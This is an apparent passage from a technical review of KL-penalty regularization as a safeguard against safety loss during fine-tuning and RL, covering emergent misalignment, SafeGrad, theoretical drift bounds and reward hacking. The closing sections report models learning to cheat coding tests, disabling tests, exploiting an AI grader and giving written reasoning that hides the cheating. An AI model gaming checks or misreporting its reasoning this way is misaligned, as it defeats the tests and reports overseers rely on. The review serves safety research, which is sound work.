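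A simpler test by the same team shows how uneven this spread can be. They taught a model to assign colors to points according to a trigger word, with words from seven categories. Retraining it to flip the colors for one category reduced its accuracy on all the others to zero. Adding examples with a single word from another category taught the model that word but restored little else. Using five words from one category also restored some accuracy in categories the examples didn't include. This test used ordinary training examples rather than a KL penalty, but it suggests that a penalty could work on the prompts it covers and still fail on others.

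### Why narrow changes may not last

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why models tend to learn the general behavior. As Kaczér and colleagues summarize it, becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming misaligned in only one domain, and the result is more stable. The first property also holds in the two-number example, where raising the medical total to 6 takes a change of length 4.2 if $g$ and $n$ increase equally, and 6 if only $n$ changes.

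According to the same summary, KL regularization suppressed the general behavior, but the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. The penalty changes which solution training reaches, but nothing keeps the model at that solution once the penalty is removed. A developer who releases weights, or lets customers fine-tune without the penalty, therefore can't count on its effect lasting.

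### Penalizing safety prompts

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, apply a KL penalty, with the reference first, to a separate set of harmful requests with safe answers. They combine it with a second technique, which removes the part of each task update that conflicts with safety. If $g_{\text{task}}$ is the gradient of the task loss and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the gradient of the KL, a conflict means that their dot product is negative. The method then replaces the task gradient with

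$$g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

For a small step, the task update then no longer raises the KL on the sampled safety prompts. (At the very first step the policy equals the reference, so the KL has no gradient and there is nothing to remove.)

Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and a quarter of the training data was harmful examples. It gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 37.5% with 100 safety examples mixed in, and 4.2% with *SafeGrad*. Accuracy on the sentiment task was about 94% in all three cases.

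In another test, Yi and colleagues kept the gradient technique and compared the KL penalty with ordinary training on refusals. With ten safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers 4.6% of the time with KL and 31.5% with ordinary refusal training. A full output distribution carries much more information than a single refusal, which is probably why ten examples were enough. The main experiments don't include KL without the gradient technique, so they don't show how well the penalty works alone. The safety prompts and the test prompts also came from versions of the same dataset, BeaverTails, so the test measured protection on prompts similar to those the penalty covered. *SafeGrad* needed nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

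### Choosing the prompts

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this choice theoretically. The fine-tuning objective includes a penalty, with weight λ, for poor predictions on a set of safety examples. The paper's bound on lost safety has one term that shrinks as $1/\lambda$ and others that depend on how far the safety examples differ from the original alignment data. Increasing λ can't reduce those other terms, so it can't make up for prompts that the developer left out.

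Their bound on lost task performance adds up only the prompts that appear in both the safety data and the task data:

$$\text{task loss} \le \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}} \hat D(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

Here $\hat D(x)$ is the share of safety examples with prompt $x$, and $\hat\mu$ and $\mu_f$ are the answers in the safety and task data, respectively. If no prompt appears in both datasets, the bound is zero. If the penalty is applied to the task data, every prompt appears in both. The theorem assumes that the network can fit both sets of answers at once, so it does not cover the interference that causes emergent misalignment.

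Chen, Shen and colleagues found in experiments with Llama-2-7B that task performance fell least when the task was code and the protected data was general text. They used ordinary instruction data as their "safety" set and measured prediction loss, so these experiments support the point about overlap but don't measure harmful behavior.

| Prompts covered | What the penalty holds most directly | Main weakness |
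|---|---|---|
| Task data | Answers to the task, including style and reasoning | Resists unusual tasks, and protects other topics only through generalization |
| General chat | Everyday behavior across many topics | Can miss rare or dangerous requests |
| Safety prompts | Refusals and other responses to similar requests | Protects other behavior, such as honest reporting, only through generalization |

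A developer could use all three with separate coefficients. A low coefficient on task data would leave the policy room to learn, while a higher one on chat and safety prompts would protect behavior that doesn't need to change for the task.

The developer also has to choose what text follows each prompt. Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL on fixed answers, many of them harmful, and PACT's experiments on refusals showed that the reference model can be a poor guide partway through such answers. Sampling responses from the policy instead takes more compute, but the penalty then applies to the total KL on the covered prompts, so the bound on how common any single behavior can become holds for them.

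### Bounds on safety drift

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, study how much safety a model can lose when KL-penalized reinforcement learning rewards only checkable success, such as a correct answer. Let $s$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. For a single prompt, the optimal policy changes the probability of a safe response by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(s,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

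The paper gives the size of this expression as an upper bound, but its proof shows that the two sides are equal. If safety and reward are independent under the reference, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change at any β.

Consider a coding problem where the reference disables a test in 1% of its responses, which we count as unsafe. Its other responses pass 10% of the time, a pass earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.25. If the responses that disable a test also pass 10% of the time, the optimal policy still writes them 1% of the time. If they always pass, their share rises to 8%.

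Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound on the drift, the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the optimal policy and the reference. In the second version of the coding example, that bound is 2.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. The covariance formula is more useful because it identifies the cause of the drift, but to use it, a developer would need to know how often unsafe responses earn the reward.

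Both results apply to one prompt at a time, at the exact optimum. Cho and colleagues argue that independence holds if the reward is zero outside the intended task. The optimal policy would then match the reference on a harmful request, provided the request was among the penalized prompts. If training never includes the request, the objective doesn't determine how the policy responds to it.

In their experiments, harmful answers fell by an average of 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. As in the studies of forgetting, training on the policy's own samples is a more likely explanation for this difference than the KL penalty, which was probably too weak to contribute much. For the models they trained themselves, the paper lists β as 0.0001 at 7 billion parameters and 0.001 at 32 billion. Even at the larger value, a reward of 1 offsets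 1,000 nats of KL divergence.

The average also combines quite different models. On the largest of the five safety tests, the share of harmful answers fell from 62.6% to 38.0% for a mathematics model with weak safeguards. It rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for the 32-billion-parameter chat model, which had more safety training to lose. The chat model's results on the other four tests changed little.

### Reward hacking on covered prompts

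Reward hacking can happen on prompts that the penalty covers. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They were following up an Anthropic result in which models that learned to exploit flaws in the company's coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests.

The team trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on difficult programming problems. The prompt described ways to cheat the tests and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat with most of the β values tried (0, 0.005 and 0.02). In a further sweep up to β = 0.1, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to cheat faster when β was lower.

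The exact theory predicts this outcome for penalties this weak. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, which would offset 200 nats of KL at β = 0.02 if the code didn't rescale the reward. Describing the cheats in the prompt also makes them more likely under the reference, so the model can adopt them with less KL. Golechha and colleagues built their code on TRL, whose KL term does little to keep rare behaviors rare. A correct penalty with a much larger β might have prevented the cheating, but it might also have stopped the models from learning to solve the problems.

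Broad misalignment after cheating was inconsistent. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, misalignment averaged 4.0% across six tests without a KL penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02. In a follow-up with three random seeds, UK AISI found that the 32-billion-parameter model still learned to cheat under the penalty, but its written reasoning stayed closer to the reference model's and often didn't reflect the cheating.

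A KL penalty also gives an honest solution no advantage over a hack that is equally likely under the reference policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the optimal policy then gives more probability to whichever has the higher measured reward.

Some newer methods target errors in the reward rather than limit the policy's distance from the reference. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward flat regions of the objective, because its theory links flatness to a more accurate reward model. This worked better than a KL penalty across the paper's experiments, and it prevented policies from exploiting an AI judge that graded their mathematics.
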